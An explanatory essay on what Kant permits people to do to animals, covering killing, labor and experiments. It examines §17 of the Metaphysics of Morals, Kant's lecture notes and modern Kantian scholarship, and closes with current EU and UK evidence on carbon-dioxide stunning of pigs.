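# What Kant Permits Us to Do to Animals: Killing, Labor and Experiments

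## What did Kant say may be done to animals?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a Prussian philosopher who based his ethics on the idea that rational beings bind themselves by laws they make themselves. He taught that human beings have duties only to human beings, and he concluded that people may kill animals, put them to work and sometimes perform painful experiments on them. But he considered cruelty to an animal a serious wrong that the cruel person does to himself.

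Kant's main statement on what may be done to animals is one paragraph in §17 of the Doctrine of Virtue, part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Scholars cite it as 6:443, its volume and page in the standard German edition. A single long sentence in that paragraph contains nearly all his permissions and prohibitions, so its wording is worth reading closely.

### The paragraph, clause by clause

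Kant begins §17 with the beauty of lifeless nature, in which he oddly includes plants as well as crystals. He writes that a tendency to destroy such beauty wantonly goes against a person's duty to himself, because it weakens a feeling that prepares people for morality, namely the readiness to love something without intending to use it.

Kant then turns to living creatures that lack reason. He says that treating animals in a way that is "violent and at the same time cruel" conflicts with a person's duty to himself "far more intimately" than wrecking crystals does (quoted in English in Müller 2022, *Kantianism for Animals*). A slip in the first edition makes the duty to *refrain* from cruelty appear to conflict with duty to oneself. The second edition of 1803 corrects this, as Schepelmann and Schönecker (2018) show in *Hinweise zur Tugendlehre-Synopse* by printing the two versions together.

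Kant condemns treatment of animals that is violent and "at the same time" cruel, which allows for violence without cruelty. If he had condemned violence alone, he would have had to condemn slaughter, because killing an animal is always violent. Instead, he counts killing animals quickly and without torment among the *Befugnisse* of human beings, the things they have authority to do. He also includes making animals work, as long as the work does not strain them beyond their strength, and remarks in brackets that people have to put up with such work too.

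By contrast, Kant finds agonizing physical experiments on animals abhorrent when people conduct them for "mere speculation", meaning inquiry aimed only at theoretical knowledge, and could reach the end without them. In *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture on what people owe to animals, the leading Kantian Korsgaard (2004) finds it unclear whether these are two conditions or one.

Kant ends the paragraph with old horses and dogs that have served for many years. A person's duty "indirectly" includes being grateful to them, he says, "just as if they were members of the household". As a direct duty, he adds, this gratitude is only ever a duty of the human being to himself. The comparison with household members may be less warm than it sounds, since the German word *Hausgenossen* was also, as Müller points out, a name for the lowest class of farm labourers.

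In the paragraph, Kant limits how people may use animals and, for experiments, the purposes they may use them for. He does not object to using animals as such.

### Persons and things

These permissions rest on a division between persons and things that Kant had drawn twelve years earlier, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A person is a being with reason that can give itself moral laws. Beings without reason, he wrote, "have only a relative worth, as means, and are therefore called things" (4:428). Their worth is relative to persons. Animals are things in this sense, along with stones and trees.

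In practice, persons and things differ in how they may be used. No one may treat a person *merely* as a means, that is, use him for another's ends as if he had no standing to limit that use. Korsgaard explains this limit through consent. A passenger may use a cab driver to reach the airport because the driver can agree to it. Using someone as a mere means is using her in a way to which she could not possibly agree, for instance by force or deception. In Kant's scheme, a thing has no such standing, so the question of its agreement does not arise.

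Kant called animals "things," but he accepted that they feel. In §16, just before the paragraph on cruelty, he sorts nature into bare matter, such as minerals; living things without sensation, such as plants; and creatures with both sensation and choice, such as animals (6:442). The suffering he speaks of in §17 is real, but it gives the animal no claim on anyone, because Kant held that a duty *to* someone is a moral constraint by that being's will, and he thought that humans are the only beings known to people whose will can constrain them in this way.

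On Kant's account, what people take for a duty to animals is therefore a duty *regarding* animals. It concerns how they treat animals, but they owe it to a human being. Kant called mistaking one for the other an "amphiboly". Müller takes this to be a confusion about the form of a duty that leaves its content intact and persists even after somebody points it out. A man who has read §16 and agrees with it may still feel that he owes it to his dog to treat it well, though on Kant's account he owes this to a human being.

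Much of this predates Kant. Müller finds that Thomas Aquinas, Maimonides and the Stoics, among others, saw kindness to animals as a duty to someone other than the animals. They thought the duty was to other people or to God, while Kant thought it was to the agent himself. His whole case against cruelty depends on that change.

### The argument from sympathy

A duty to oneself is a duty whose object is one's own person. People owe it to themselves, Kant thought, to stay capable of doing what morality asks of them. From this he gets to the treatment of animals in a few steps:

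1. Cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy with their suffering.
2. Sympathy is a natural disposition that Kant calls "very serviceable to morality" in dealings with other people, and cruelty to animals weakens it and little by little wears it away.
3. People have a duty to themselves to preserve the natural dispositions that help them act morally.
4. Cruelty to animals therefore violates a duty to oneself.

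Kant uses "sympathy" to mean pleasure at another's joy and pain at another's suffering (6:456). It doesn't require sharing the other's sensation, or even imagining it. In Müller's example, a person who sympathises with someone who has a toothache feels bad at the sight but feels no toothache. People can therefore sympathise with creatures whose inner lives are very unlike ours. According to Müller, noticing suffering has to make a person feel bad about it, and feeling bad has to make them want to help. Neither response makes a person good in Kant's view, since acting on a feeling is still acting on inclination. But a person whose feelings already incline them to do what duty requires has less resistance to overcome.

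Müller thinks the argument rules out more than torment. It would plausibly also forbid numbing oneself to the sight of suffering, and feeling sympathy without acting on it. Kant also advises people not to avoid the places where the poor live, because seeing poverty keeps sympathy alive (6:457). He gives no parallel advice to seek out the suffering of animals; in their case, he wants people to cultivate gratitude.

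Müller argues that the duty in Kant's published text is to keep oneself in good moral condition. A person who tortures an animal breaks this duty in the act of cruelty, even if no human being ever comes to harm through him. On this reading, a castaway who tortures a goat does wrong the moment he does it, even if he will live alone on his island until he dies. Many readers have instead taken Kant to be predicting that people who torment animals will go on to torment people, which Müller considers a misreading.

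The same point weakens Arthur Schopenhauer's famous complaint that, on Kant's view, people are to have sympathy for animals "only for practice" (quoted in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, 2014). Schopenhauer was right that the animal's pain carries no weight of its own in Kant's argument. But "practice" suggests that sympathy for animals is wasted if a person never has the chance to show it to other people, and the castaway's duty doesn't depend on having that chance.

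The argument still needs its first step, a claim about human psychology. In *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, a critical study of Kant's modern defenders, Camenzind (2021) holds that the complaint about fragile psychological claims applies only to Kant's lectures, not to his book. That seems too generous. The book doesn't need the claim that cruel people go on to harm other people, but it does need the claim that cruelty dulls sympathy. If someone could torture animals all his life without losing any sympathy, §17 would give him no reason to stop. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, an article on animal welfare in Kant, accepts that we would have no such duty if neglecting it did not damage our moral capacities.

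### How strict is the duty?

Kant divides duties into perfect and imperfect. A perfect duty forbids a definite kind of act, whatever a person's inclinations. An imperfect duty requires people to adopt some end, such as helping others, but lets them judge how and how much to do for it. Camenzind places the protection of animals among the perfect duties to oneself, which he describes as Kant's highest category. If so, a person may not be even a little cruel for the sake of convenience, or make up for cruelty by being kind on other days.

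The layout of the book gives him some support, since Kant begins discussing imperfect duties to oneself only at §19, after he has finished with animals. But Kant calls §§16–18 an "episodic section", a digression, and also uses it to discuss religion. The content supports him better, because "Do not treat animals cruelly" forbids a definite kind of act. Gratitude to an old horse is harder to classify, since Kant names a feeling and does not tell the owner what to do about it.

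### Two meanings of "indirect duty"

The word "indirectly" in Kant's remark on old horses has caused much confusion, because writers on animal ethics now use it in a sense that Kant seldom intended. Müller distinguishes the two senses.

The current sense of "indirect duty" comes from the American philosopher Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights. He uses it to mean a duty that a person owes to somebody other than its main beneficiary. For example, if a babysitter promises a father to look after his child for the evening, the child benefits, but the babysitter owes it to the father to keep the promise. Kant's duty regarding animals is indirect in this sense, since a horse benefits from the duty but its owner owes it to himself.

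Kant mostly used "indirect duty" to mean something required only as a means to fulfilling a duty. Timmermann gives the example of a debtor who can repay only by cheque. The debtor has an indirect duty to write one, but the moral good lies in settling the debt, not in writing the cheque. Kant's own examples include promoting one's own happiness (4:399) and acquiring wealth (6:388). Neither is a duty in itself, but someone who is too miserable or too poor may be unable to fulfil his real duties.

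Treating animals with sympathy is an indirect duty in both Kant's sense and Regan's. Müller calls it doubly indirect because people keep up their sympathy so that they can act on it, and acting on it is only a means of promoting other people's happiness.

Kantians disagree about whether indirect duties are genuine duties. Timmermann regards them as duties only in a manner of speaking, and concludes that nothing about the animal itself makes decent treatment morally good. He reports that Onora O'Neill and Lara Denis consider them genuine. Camenzind claims that a perfect duty protects animals. This need not contradict Timmermann's view if the duty is strict because of something in the human being. On this account, people have a strict duty not to ruin their own moral capacities, and that duty requires them to spare the animals they encounter.

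### The book and the lecture notes

Kant also spoke about animals in his ethics courses, and students' notes survive in volume 27 of the standard edition. The fullest are known as the Collins notes (27:458–460), and a later set by Vigilantius has a short passage (27:710). The notes are livelier than the book, and in them Kant tells how the philosopher Leibniz, after studying a little worm, carefully put it back on its leaf.

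The notes are also weaker evidence. Kant did not authorise them and, as Camenzind reports, distrusted such notes in general. The people who handed them down and edited them did so with varying care. Camenzind compared the surviving versions of the section on animals and found that they agree closely. This agreement is evidence for the gist of what Kant said, though less so for any single phrase, and it could also have come from students copying one another.

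The book of 1797 takes precedence wherever these texts differ, because it is the latest of them and the only one Kant wrote for print. Vigilantius's notes come from the winter of 1793/94, when Kant gave the course for the last time. The teaching that Collins recorded is older. Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, dates the lectures that contain it to the start of Kant's critical period, which began with the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1781.

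| Act | Kant's verdict | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Quick killing without torment | Permits | 6:443 |
| Work within the animal's strength | Permits | 6:443 |
| Violent and cruel treatment | Condemns | 6:443 |
| Agonizing experiments for mere speculation, where the end is attainable without them | Condemns | 6:443 |
| Painful experiments for a good purpose | Permits | Collins, 27:460 |
| Killing for mere sport | Condemns | Collins, 27:460 |
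| Shooting a horse or dog that is no longer useful | Condemns | Collins, 27:459 |
| Tormenting animals, leaving them in distress or treating them without love | Condemns | Vigilantius, 27:710 |

The book and the notes are broadly consistent about what may be done to animals, but they differ on the basis of our duties regarding them. In Collins's notes, Kant calls duties to animals "indirect duties to humanity" (27:459), and elsewhere he treats all duties regarding animals as duties to other people (27:413). In the book, he treats them as duties to oneself.

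Müller and Timmermann attribute the difference to the note-taker. Timmermann suspects that Kant said in the lecture hall what he later printed. The word "humanity" leaves some room for this, because Kant also speaks of the humanity in one's own person. But the lectures contain a parallel remark on lifeless nature, quoted by Guyer, that is harder to reconcile with this reading because it appeals to the interests of other people: nobody should spoil natural beauty, since what one man cannot use may be of use to someone else, and so he "ought to consider his neighbor". By 1793/94 the tone has changed, and Vigilantius reports Kant as saying that to treat animals without love "is demeaning to ourselves". A change of mind between the early lectures and the book would explain all of this at least as well as a student's error, though the evidence is thin and mostly in students' words.

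Kant's position varied slightly even in print. In the 1797 heading of §16, the error is mistaking a duty to oneself for a duty to others. In the 1803 edition, it is mistaking a duty "to oneself or other human beings" for a duty to other beings. But in the text under the heading, the supposed duty to other beings is still only a duty to oneself.

The reason for the duty affects which acts it forbids. Collins also reports Kant as saying that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards people. If the duty is owed to those people, it applies only when there are people whom the hardness might affect. The castaway would then be free to go on being cruel to his goat, though the argument Kant published would still forbid it.

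## Why does Kant think animals may be used at all?

In §17, Kant limits how people may use animals but doesn't explain why they may use them at all. His reasons appear in the *Groundwork*, in an essay on the beginnings of human history, in a remark in his *Anthropology*, and in §16. Only the *Groundwork* and §16 contain arguments. In the essay and the *Anthropology*, he describes a human privilege he already takes for granted.

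### The argument by elimination

In the *Groundwork*, Kant looks for something with absolute worth, meaning worth that doesn't depend on anybody's happening to want it. He thinks a moral law that binds everyone needs such a thing as its ground. At 4:428 he goes through the candidates and keeps only one:

1. The objects of people's inclinations have worth only because people want them. If nobody were ever hungry, bread would be worth nothing.
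2. The inclinations themselves have no absolute worth either, since Kant thinks every rational being would wish to be free of them.
3. Beings without reason, which owe their existence to nature and not to our will, have only relative worth, as means.
4. Persons remain, and they are ends in themselves.

Kant argues for rejecting the objects of inclination and inclinations themselves, but gives no argument for rejecting beings without reason. Camenzind thinks Kant has animals in mind here, because they act only from inclination, which Kant has just dismissed. But the fact that animals act only from inclination doesn't show that their existence matters only to us, since a horse's life goes well or badly for the horse whether or not anyone has a use for it.

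Kant also overlooks the possibility that an animal could be neither an end in itself nor a mere means, though his own theory allows it. Korsgaard points out that people value some things for their own sake without regarding them as ends in themselves. Kant accepts this in §17, where he praises the readiness to love something in nature without intending to use it. Korsgaard adds that this kind of worth would not protect animals in general, because a thing has it only if somebody happens to care about that thing.

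Kant gives a fuller argument for the worth of persons. He says that every human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself. On Korsgaard's interpretation, people treat themselves as mattering when they treat the things they want as worth pursuing and expect others to help them. Every other rational being thinks of itself in the same way and on the same rational ground, so each must grant to the others what he claims for himself (4:429). An animal wants things too, but in Kant's view it cannot ask whether they are worth pursuing, so the argument doesn't extend to animals. It leaves open whether they have worth of their own.

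### The sheep and its pelt

In "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), Kant retells the Garden of Eden story as the awakening of reason. Human beings learn to try foods outside their instinctive diet, then to restrain their sexual desire, and then to think about the future, including their own deaths. Finally, man realises that he is the end for which nature exists. He tells a sheep that nature gave it its pelt "not for your own use, but for mine", then takes the pelt and wears it (8:114). From then on, Kant writes, man stops seeing animals as fellow creatures and sees them as instruments for whatever ends he pleases.

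The German word *Pelz* can mean "fleece" or "pelt". Korsgaard changed the published translation from "fleece" to "pelt" because a sheep can easily share its fleece, and the milder word makes the scene seem less harsh than it is. She also finds it haunting that the man is still talking to the sheep when he stops regarding it as a fellow creature.

In Kant's story, human equality comes from the same discovery. The man realises that he may not speak to another human being as he spoke to the sheep, because other people share equally in the gifts of nature. He is now the equal of all rational beings. Kant thus presents the claim to be nobody's instrument and the claim to use animals as instruments as parts of the same insight.

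But the scene does not justify the use of animals. Kant says the man "became aware of a prerogative" he had by nature, so the man must already have had it. Camenzind objects that, since Darwin, nobody can seriously believe that sheepskin came into being for human benefit. This is a good objection to the story, but it may not apply to Kant's reasons. According to Korsgaard, Kant believed the world was made for human beings because he thought only they were ends in themselves, and not the other way round.

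Kant is blunter in the *Anthropology* (1798), where he writes that having the idea "I" makes a human being a person, who differs in rank and dignity from things such as animals, "with which one can do as one likes" (7:127). He published this a year after condemning cruelty to animals. The two passages are consistent if he means that the only limits on what people may do to animals come from duties to human beings, including oneself.

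Kant had made a similar point in his lectures. According to the Collins notes, animals exist only as means because they lack self-consciousness (27:458–459, quoted in Sargentis's defence of Kant's view, *Kant on our duties regarding animals*). Camenzind replies that such a difference does not settle how humans should treat animals. A creature that discovered that only it could reflect on itself might conclude that it should look after the others, or leave them alone.

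### The argument from obligation

In §16, Kant argues that people have duties only to human beings, because a duty to someone is constraint by that being's will (6:442). Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974), quote the two conditions he derives from this. The one who constrains must be a person, and must be someone we can meet in experience. Only human beings satisfy both conditions, since animals are not persons and we do not meet God or angels, which Kant discusses in the same section, in experience.

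Korsgaard explains how one being's will can constrain another. A cat that sees a mouse is aware of the mouse as something to chase. A human being who wants something is also aware of wanting it, and can ask whether she has good reason to act on it. According to Kant, she answers this by asking whether she could will that everyone act on her principle.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his would not get him the money. He therefore cannot will his principle as a law for everyone. By rejecting it, he makes a law against such promises that binds him and every other rational being, and the lender can hold him to it. To have a lawgiving will is to make laws in this way. The cat has no such will because, in Korsgaard's account, it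 acts on principles without being conscious of them and so cannot turn them into laws.

Kant did not think this made animals machines. Sargentis cites a note in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) where Kant rejects that view, attributing it to Descartes, and says that animals act on representations, as we do. But sensuous impulses determine their choices, and they cannot bind anyone by a law.

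Broadie and Pybus object that Kant merely assumes that human beings are the only rational beings we know. They are right, and Korsgaard accepts that some other animals may turn out to be rational. If so, Kant would have to count those animals as persons, but his argument would still apply to the rest.

### From obligation to worth

Korsgaard thinks that, for Kant, animals are not ends in themselves because they cannot put us under an obligation. On her reading, he does not start from the idea that animals are worth less than we are and conclude that we have no duties to them. She supports this reading with two statements from the *Groundwork*: that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it (4:436), and that a rational being can be an end in itself only through morality, because only morality makes it a lawgiver (4:435).

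Broadie and Pybus instead start from respect. They read Kant as holding that only persons deserve respect, so only persons limit what we may do, and we may use everything else merely as a means. Korsgaard's reading has the advantage of explaining the gap in the elimination argument. If all worth comes from lawgiving, Kant needs no separate reason to rule out beings that cannot give laws. But much then depends on whether a being that cannot obligate us has only relative worth.

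Camenzind denies that this follows. Kant describes morality as a reciprocal relation in which every person both makes the law and is subject to it. He calls the resulting community of persons the "kingdom of ends". Camenzind agrees that animals cannot be equal members of it. But he thinks this describes only how persons stand to one another, and that Kant would need two further arguments to get from there to the use of animals:

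- an argument that everything else has only instrumental value for persons;
- an argument that persons have a right to treat everything else as a mere means.

He finds neither in Kant. Sargentis reports K. M. Stamatis's milder view that being moral agents makes human beings different in kind from animals but not higher. Stamatis's view is hard to reconcile with the *Anthropology*, where Kant speaks of rank. It would also make a right to use animals harder to explain, since a difference in kind does not by itself give one being a right over another.

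Camenzind illustrates the gap with Kant's own political philosophy. Kant distinguished active citizens, who vote, from "passive citizens", among whom he counted women, children, apprentices and house servants (6:314–315). The law protects passive citizens even though they have no part in making it. The fact that active citizens make laws for one another does not imply that everyone else has only instrumental value, or that voters may use servants as mere means. Camenzind thinks the fact that persons make moral laws for one another likewise does not imply that animals have only instrumental value or that persons may use them as mere means.

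Korsgaard uses the same comparison. Suppose only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech. A woman cannot make a law that compels a man to let her speak, but she can demand that he let her speak by appealing to a law whose authority he accepts. Korsgaard concludes that Kant confuses the ability to make a law with the ability to have a claim under it.

### What a Kantian can reply

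Kant's account of passive citizens weakens the comparison between them and animals. He says that their dependence on others takes nothing away from their freedom and equality as human beings (6:315). They can't vote, but they still have a lawgiving will in the moral sense, and Camenzind himself notes that women and servants meet the criterion of reasoning. A Kantian can therefore say that the law protects servants because they are persons, and that animals lack this standing. This answers the comparison, but it doesn't supply either of the arguments that Camenzind says are missing.

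A Kantian can also question what animals would gain from a law that persons made to protect them. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, points out that Korsgaard keeps Kant's idea that a duty to someone requires mutual moral constraint. He concludes that her duties "towards" animals are really duties regarding animals. If so, when persons legislate against cruelty to horses, they take on a duty to one another, and the horses benefit. Kant could accept such a law without giving up §16.

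Sargentis argues that Kant's ethics cannot include direct duties to animals without breaking its own basic principles. For Kant, obligation holds between persons who stand under common laws, and he defines the kingdom of ends as a union of rational beings through such laws (4:433). Sargentis thinks a theory gives up this idea if it allows obligation without a second person who does the obligating. This is a strong defence of the claim that we have no duties *to* animals, but it does not show that we have a right to use them.

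The best explanation of our right to use animals is what Kant means by *Befugnis*, the word he uses for the permissions in §17. In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he defines it as freedom that no opposing imperative limits (6:222). On this definition, a farmer needs no special title over a horse to harness it, as long as he has no duty not to. If the argument from obligation is sound, he has no such duty to the horse, so he may harness it unless doing so breaks a duty to a human being. This fits §17, where Kant gives reasons for what he forbids but none for permitting quick killing or moderate work.

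An opposing imperative might still come from another part of Kant's theory, such as his test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Broadie and Pybus find no contradiction in everyone treating animals as if they could not suffer. Korsgaard agrees that the test does not rule out eating animals or hunting them for sport, since these methods work however many people use them. But stabbing people also works however many people do it, so she concludes that the test is flawed. Kantians usually then turn to the rule against using anyone as a mere means, but Kant applies that rule only to persons.

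The reply from *Befugnis* therefore establishes the right to use animals that Camenzind demands, but doesn't supply the argument about their worth that he also demands. A Kantian could say that people may use animals because they have no duty not to, and leave open whether an animal's life has worth of its own. Kant went further and called animals things. Even the more modest position depends on Kant's premise in §16 that a duty to a being is always constraint by that being's will.

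Broadie and Pybus reject Kant's position because it conflicts with the ordinary view that an animal's capacity to suffer in itself limits what we may do to it. This conflict is awkward for Kant, who thought that ordinary people already know what duty requires and that philosophy only makes their principle clear to them (4:403–404). Sargentis acknowledges the tension and answers that ordinary thinking about animals contains the amphiboly, the confusion of duties regarding animals with duties to them. He considers this confusion morally harmless, since it makes people extend their duties rather than evade them, but he thinks Kant had to expose it because he was committed to critical reflection. This explains why Kant departed from ordinary opinion, but it gives no independent reason to think that ordinary opinion is confused, because it is confused only if Kant is right about what a duty to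 someone is.

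## When may an animal be killed?

If people owe animals nothing, the only limits on killing them come from what people owe to human beings, including themselves. In §17, Kant says the killing must be swift and without torment (*behände (ohne Qual verrichtete) Tötung*, 6:443). He says nothing there about the reason for the killing. The ban on killing for sport that readers often attribute to him rests on the lecture notes, where his remark is narrower than those readers suggest.

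### Swift, and without torment

English readers usually meet the condition in a stricter form than Kant wrote. Korsgaard, who works from Mary Gregor's translation, reports that the killing must be done "quickly and without pain". The ordinary German word for pain is *Schmerz*, but Kant wrote *Qual*, which means torment or agony and shares a root with *Tierquälerei*, the German for cruelty to animals. Later in the sentence he calls the experiments he abhors *martervoll*, full of torture. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Beispiele für geschlossene/halboffene Aufgaben*, a German teaching sheet, reprints the paragraph.

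Whether the rule forbids pain or only torment matters in practice. Suppose a farmer cuts the throat of a conscious pig, which passes out some seconds later. He has broken a rule against pain, but whether he has broken a rule against torment depends on how badly the pig suffers and for how long. A rule against pain would also have permitted very few killings in 1797, when butchers had no anaesthetics and could at best hope that the first blow to the head worked.

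"No torment" is the better reading. Kant seems to be permitting something that people around him did every day. He also permits work up to the limit of an animal's strength, which is bound to involve some discomfort, so he isn't asking people to spare animals every unpleasant feeling. But his reason for the duty counts somewhat against this reading. Sympathy is pain at another's suffering, and even a few seconds of pain count as suffering. A farmer who causes that pain has to act briefly against his sympathy, and Kant never says how often a person can do that before his sympathy weakens.

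The word *behände* comes from the word for hand and means deft as well as fast, so a clumsy owner who needs three blows has not killed *behände*, however quickly he swings. It is less clear whether speed is a separate condition or only a way of preventing torment. If it were separate, someone who killed an animal slowly but painlessly would break Kant's rule. Kant can hardly have meant this, since such a death involves no suffering to sympathize with.

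### Why the death itself does not count

A painless death still deprives an animal of the rest of its life, but Kant gives this loss no weight because he thinks we owe animals nothing. The duty that restricts killing protects the killer's sympathy, and in §17 Kant speaks only of sympathy with animals' *suffering*. Killing an animal without making it suffer therefore does not affect that feeling.

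Sympathy in Kant's wider sense includes pleasure at another's joy, so someone who likes watching piglets play may be sorry when they are slaughtered. But his duty is to preserve his own capacity for such pleasure, and he can still enjoy watching the next litter.

None of this applies to persons. Kant condemns even painless suicide because it destroys a being capable of morality (6:422–423), and a painless murder still wrongs the victim.

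Two philosophers who thought that animal suffering mattered for its own sake permitted killing animals on much the same terms as Kant, so his permission may not stem from his denial that people have duties to animals. One was Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian famous for saying that the question about animals is whether they can suffer. *Willensmetaphysik und Tierethik* (Wolf, 1998), a lecture on the metaphysics of the will and animal ethics, quotes a little-known passage in which Bentham gives two reasons why eating animals is acceptable. They do not have our long and cruel anticipations of the future, he wrote, and the death we give them can always be less painful than the one that awaits them in nature.

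Schopenhauer, who mocked Kant's account, also defended eating meat. He argued that people, especially in the North, would suffer more from going without meat than an animal suffers from a quick and unforeseen death. He also thought people should use chloroform to make that death even easier. Wolf objects that this reasoning is too convenient, because even people with plenty of plant food could tell themselves that giving up meat would frustrate them more than a quick death hurts a few animals.

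Bentham and Schopenhauer base their permission to kill animals on facts about animals. Bentham would have to reconsider if pigs turned out to anticipate the future, and Wolf believes that horses, cows, dogs and cats do have memories and expectations. Kant would have to change his view only if pigs turned out to be persons.

This makes Kant's view of animals cruder, but it spares him a problem about human beings. Wolf points out that if killing is bad because it frustrates plans for the future, then killing a holy ascetic who has given up all his plans would be less bad than killing a manager whose diary is full for the next two years. Wolf calls this "the nasty conclusion". Kant avoids it because the ascetic and the manager are both persons, however many plans they have.

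### Reasons for killing, and the ban on sport

Korsgaard notes that Kant does not say why people should kill animals and never directly discusses eating them, though she presumes that food is one of the reasons he has in mind. He doesn't need to list acceptable reasons, because he defines as permitted anything that no duty forbids. On this view, giving up meat is morally indifferent. Wolf contrasts this with Schopenhauer, who seems to have thought that giving up meat was morally good, but a choice for saints and ascetics that could not be demanded of everyone.

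The supposed exception is sport. Korsgaard reports that for Kant the killing "cannot be for the sake of mere sport", and her source is Collins 27:460. In the English *Lectures on Ethics*, whose text closely matches Collins's notes at this point, Kant is discussing people who experiment on living animals. He says that they act cruelly but can justify it, and that "any such cruelty for sport cannot be justified". He doesn't say here whether people may kill for sport without being cruel.

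Most hunting for sport would break even this narrower rule if the hunters knew that the chase terrifies the animal or that a bad shot may leave it wounded. A clean kill is harder to judge. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant says that Leibniz put his worm back on its leaf because he would have been sorry "to destroy such a creature for no reason", a natural feeling in a humane man. This shows what Kant admired, but it doesn't amount to a prohibition.

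Kant's remarks on lifeless nature at the start of §17 offer a stronger basis for objecting to pointless killing. If smashing crystals for the sake of it violates a person's duty to himself, shooting a healthy deer for the sake of it presumably does too. Kant doesn't draw this conclusion, and it would protect the deer no more than a crystal, and only from people who had no use for its death.

### One pig, three reasons

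Suppose a man kills his pig with a single well-placed shot that it neither expects nor feels. How much does his reason matter?

If he wants to eat the pig, Kant has no objection, either in print or in the lecture notes.

Perhaps he is moving to town and can't be bothered to find the pig a new home. This reason is much weaker, but the killing is just as quick and painless, so it still falls within the permission in §17. He also isn't destroying for destruction's sake, since he wants to be rid of an expense. A humane man might be sorry, as Leibniz would have been about the worm. Kant would also consider gratitude if the animal were an old horse or dog, but that doesn't apply here because the pig has never worked for anyone.

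If a man kills a pig painlessly for fun, whether Kant can object depends on what the man enjoys. If he enjoys the difficulty of the shot, an inanimate target would have pleased him as much, and it is hard to name a duty in §17 that he breaks. If he enjoys ending a life, he comes close to the love of destruction that Kant condemns. If he hoped to see the pig suffer, he is encouraging in himself a pleasure that is the reverse of sympathy. Kant has good reason to object to that, even though the pig was harmed no more than one killed for food.

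The pig loses the same thing each time. Where Kant's verdict changes, it changes because of the man's state of mind.

### Butchers, doctors and juries

According to the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant remarked in the same lecture that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because they are accustomed to the sight of death and hardened by it (27:459–460). Whether or not English courts had such a rule, Kant attributes the hardening to the sight of death and doesn't mention cruelty.

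Shortly before this, Kant had described William Hogarth's engravings *The Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which a boy pinches the tail of a dog or cat, later runs over a child with his cart, and ends as a murderer. Hogarth's villain is cruel from the start, but Kant seems to expect a butcher to grow hard even if he kills every pig with one clean blow and so is cruel to none of them.

This is a problem for §17, which permits painless killing. If the sight of death is enough to dull sympathy, painless killing can do the same damage as cruelty, though perhaps more slowly, so the duty that forbids cruelty ought to limit killing too. A farmer who kills one pig each winter might keep his sympathy, while a slaughterman who kills all day loses his. Each of the slaughterman's killings would seem permissible on its own, but he would have a duty to himself to stop at some point.

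Some Kantians have gone further and taken Kant's view to condemn factory farming, a claim for which later writers cite Egonsson's *Kant's vegetarianism* (1997). The remark about butchers offers one route from Kant's premises to a vegetarian conclusion:

1. To supply a society with meat, some people have to kill animals again and again.
2. People who kill again and again get used to death and lose some of their sympathy.
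3. Everyone has a duty to himself to preserve his sympathy.
4. So nobody should do this work, and without it most people would have no meat.

The argument bears on the people who kill more directly than on those who eat, since a diner may never see an animal die.

Kant's mention of doctors alongside butchers weakens the argument that butchery is wrong because it hardens people. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody should practise medicine, so hardening people cannot be enough to make an occupation wrong. A vegetarian could answer that doctors save lives, whereas butchers mostly cater to a taste wherever people have other food. This is a reasonable distinction, but it requires comparing the reasons for killing, and Kant makes no such comparison in §17.

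A better reply is that killing without cruelty does not dull sympathy. Müller suggests that slaughterhouse workers may well sympathise with the animals and regret killing them, but judge that other concerns, such as earning a living, matter more. They would still be inclined to help a suffering animal or person elsewhere. Müller quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks "almost any legitimate, non-trivial motive" is enough to separate such an act from a generally cruel or insensitive character. On this account, Kant can object only once the worker's regret begins to fade. Müller means this as a criticism, because he thinks Kant demands too little, but it is also the best defence of the permission to kill.

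Still, it shows only that a person *can* kill regularly and keep his sympathy. Kant's remark about butchers suggests that in practice many lose their sympathy.

Müller also discusses an objection from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked why killing animals should brutalise anyone if there is nothing wrong with it in itself. Nozick argued that a person who keeps the line between animals and persons clearly in mind should be no more likely to harm people afterwards. Müller answers that the objection doesn't apply to Kant, who thinks cruelty to animals is never all right in itself because it always violates a duty to oneself. That answer covers cruelty but not painless killing, which Kant permits. So Nozick's question still applies to the remark about butchers, who become hardened even though what they do is permissible.

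Habit probably affects people's feelings whatever they believe. A surgeon knows that his patients are persons, but after a few hundred operations he may no longer flinch at the sight of blood. Psychologists would have to find out whether he has lost some of his sympathy or only the flinch, and the same is true for butchers. Kant's evidence, a story about English juries, is too weak to settle either question.

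### Pigs and carbon dioxide

We have better evidence on whether the killing itself is painless. Slaughterhouses today usually stun pigs, making them unconscious before bleeding them to death. They use carbon dioxide to slaughter 90% of pigs in England and Wales and an estimated 67% in the European Union, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Position on alternatives to high concentration CO2 for the slaughter of pigs* (2026). The organization campaigns against the method, but its description of how the gas works is straightforward.

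Workers move a small group of pigs into a cage and lower it into a well, where the air is usually 80–90% carbon dioxide. As the pigs breathe in the gas, their blood and the fluid around the brain become more acidic. This suppresses brain activity, and the pigs gradually lose consciousness. Slaughterhouses favor the method because it lets them stun pigs in groups and process large numbers.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food and animal welfare, published a scientific opinion on pig slaughter in 2020. Experts reviewed each stage of the process, from the pigs' arrival through stunning to bleeding, and listed the hazards to their welfare. According to EFSA's *Pigs at slaughter*, a summary of the opinion, they found 30 hazards and traced 29 of them to staff failings, with causes such as poor training and fatigue. The figures are for kinds of hazard, so they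 don't measure how many pigs suffer from each one or how often stunning fails.

FarmingUK's *EU rules out CO2 pig stunning ban as UK weighs phase-out* quotes EFSA's conclusion that high levels of carbon dioxide are "highly aversive" and cause pain, fear and respiratory distress. The Brussels Times' *Why gassing pigs before slaughter is not humane*, which argues for ending the practice, reports that EFSA considered this suffering inherent in the method.

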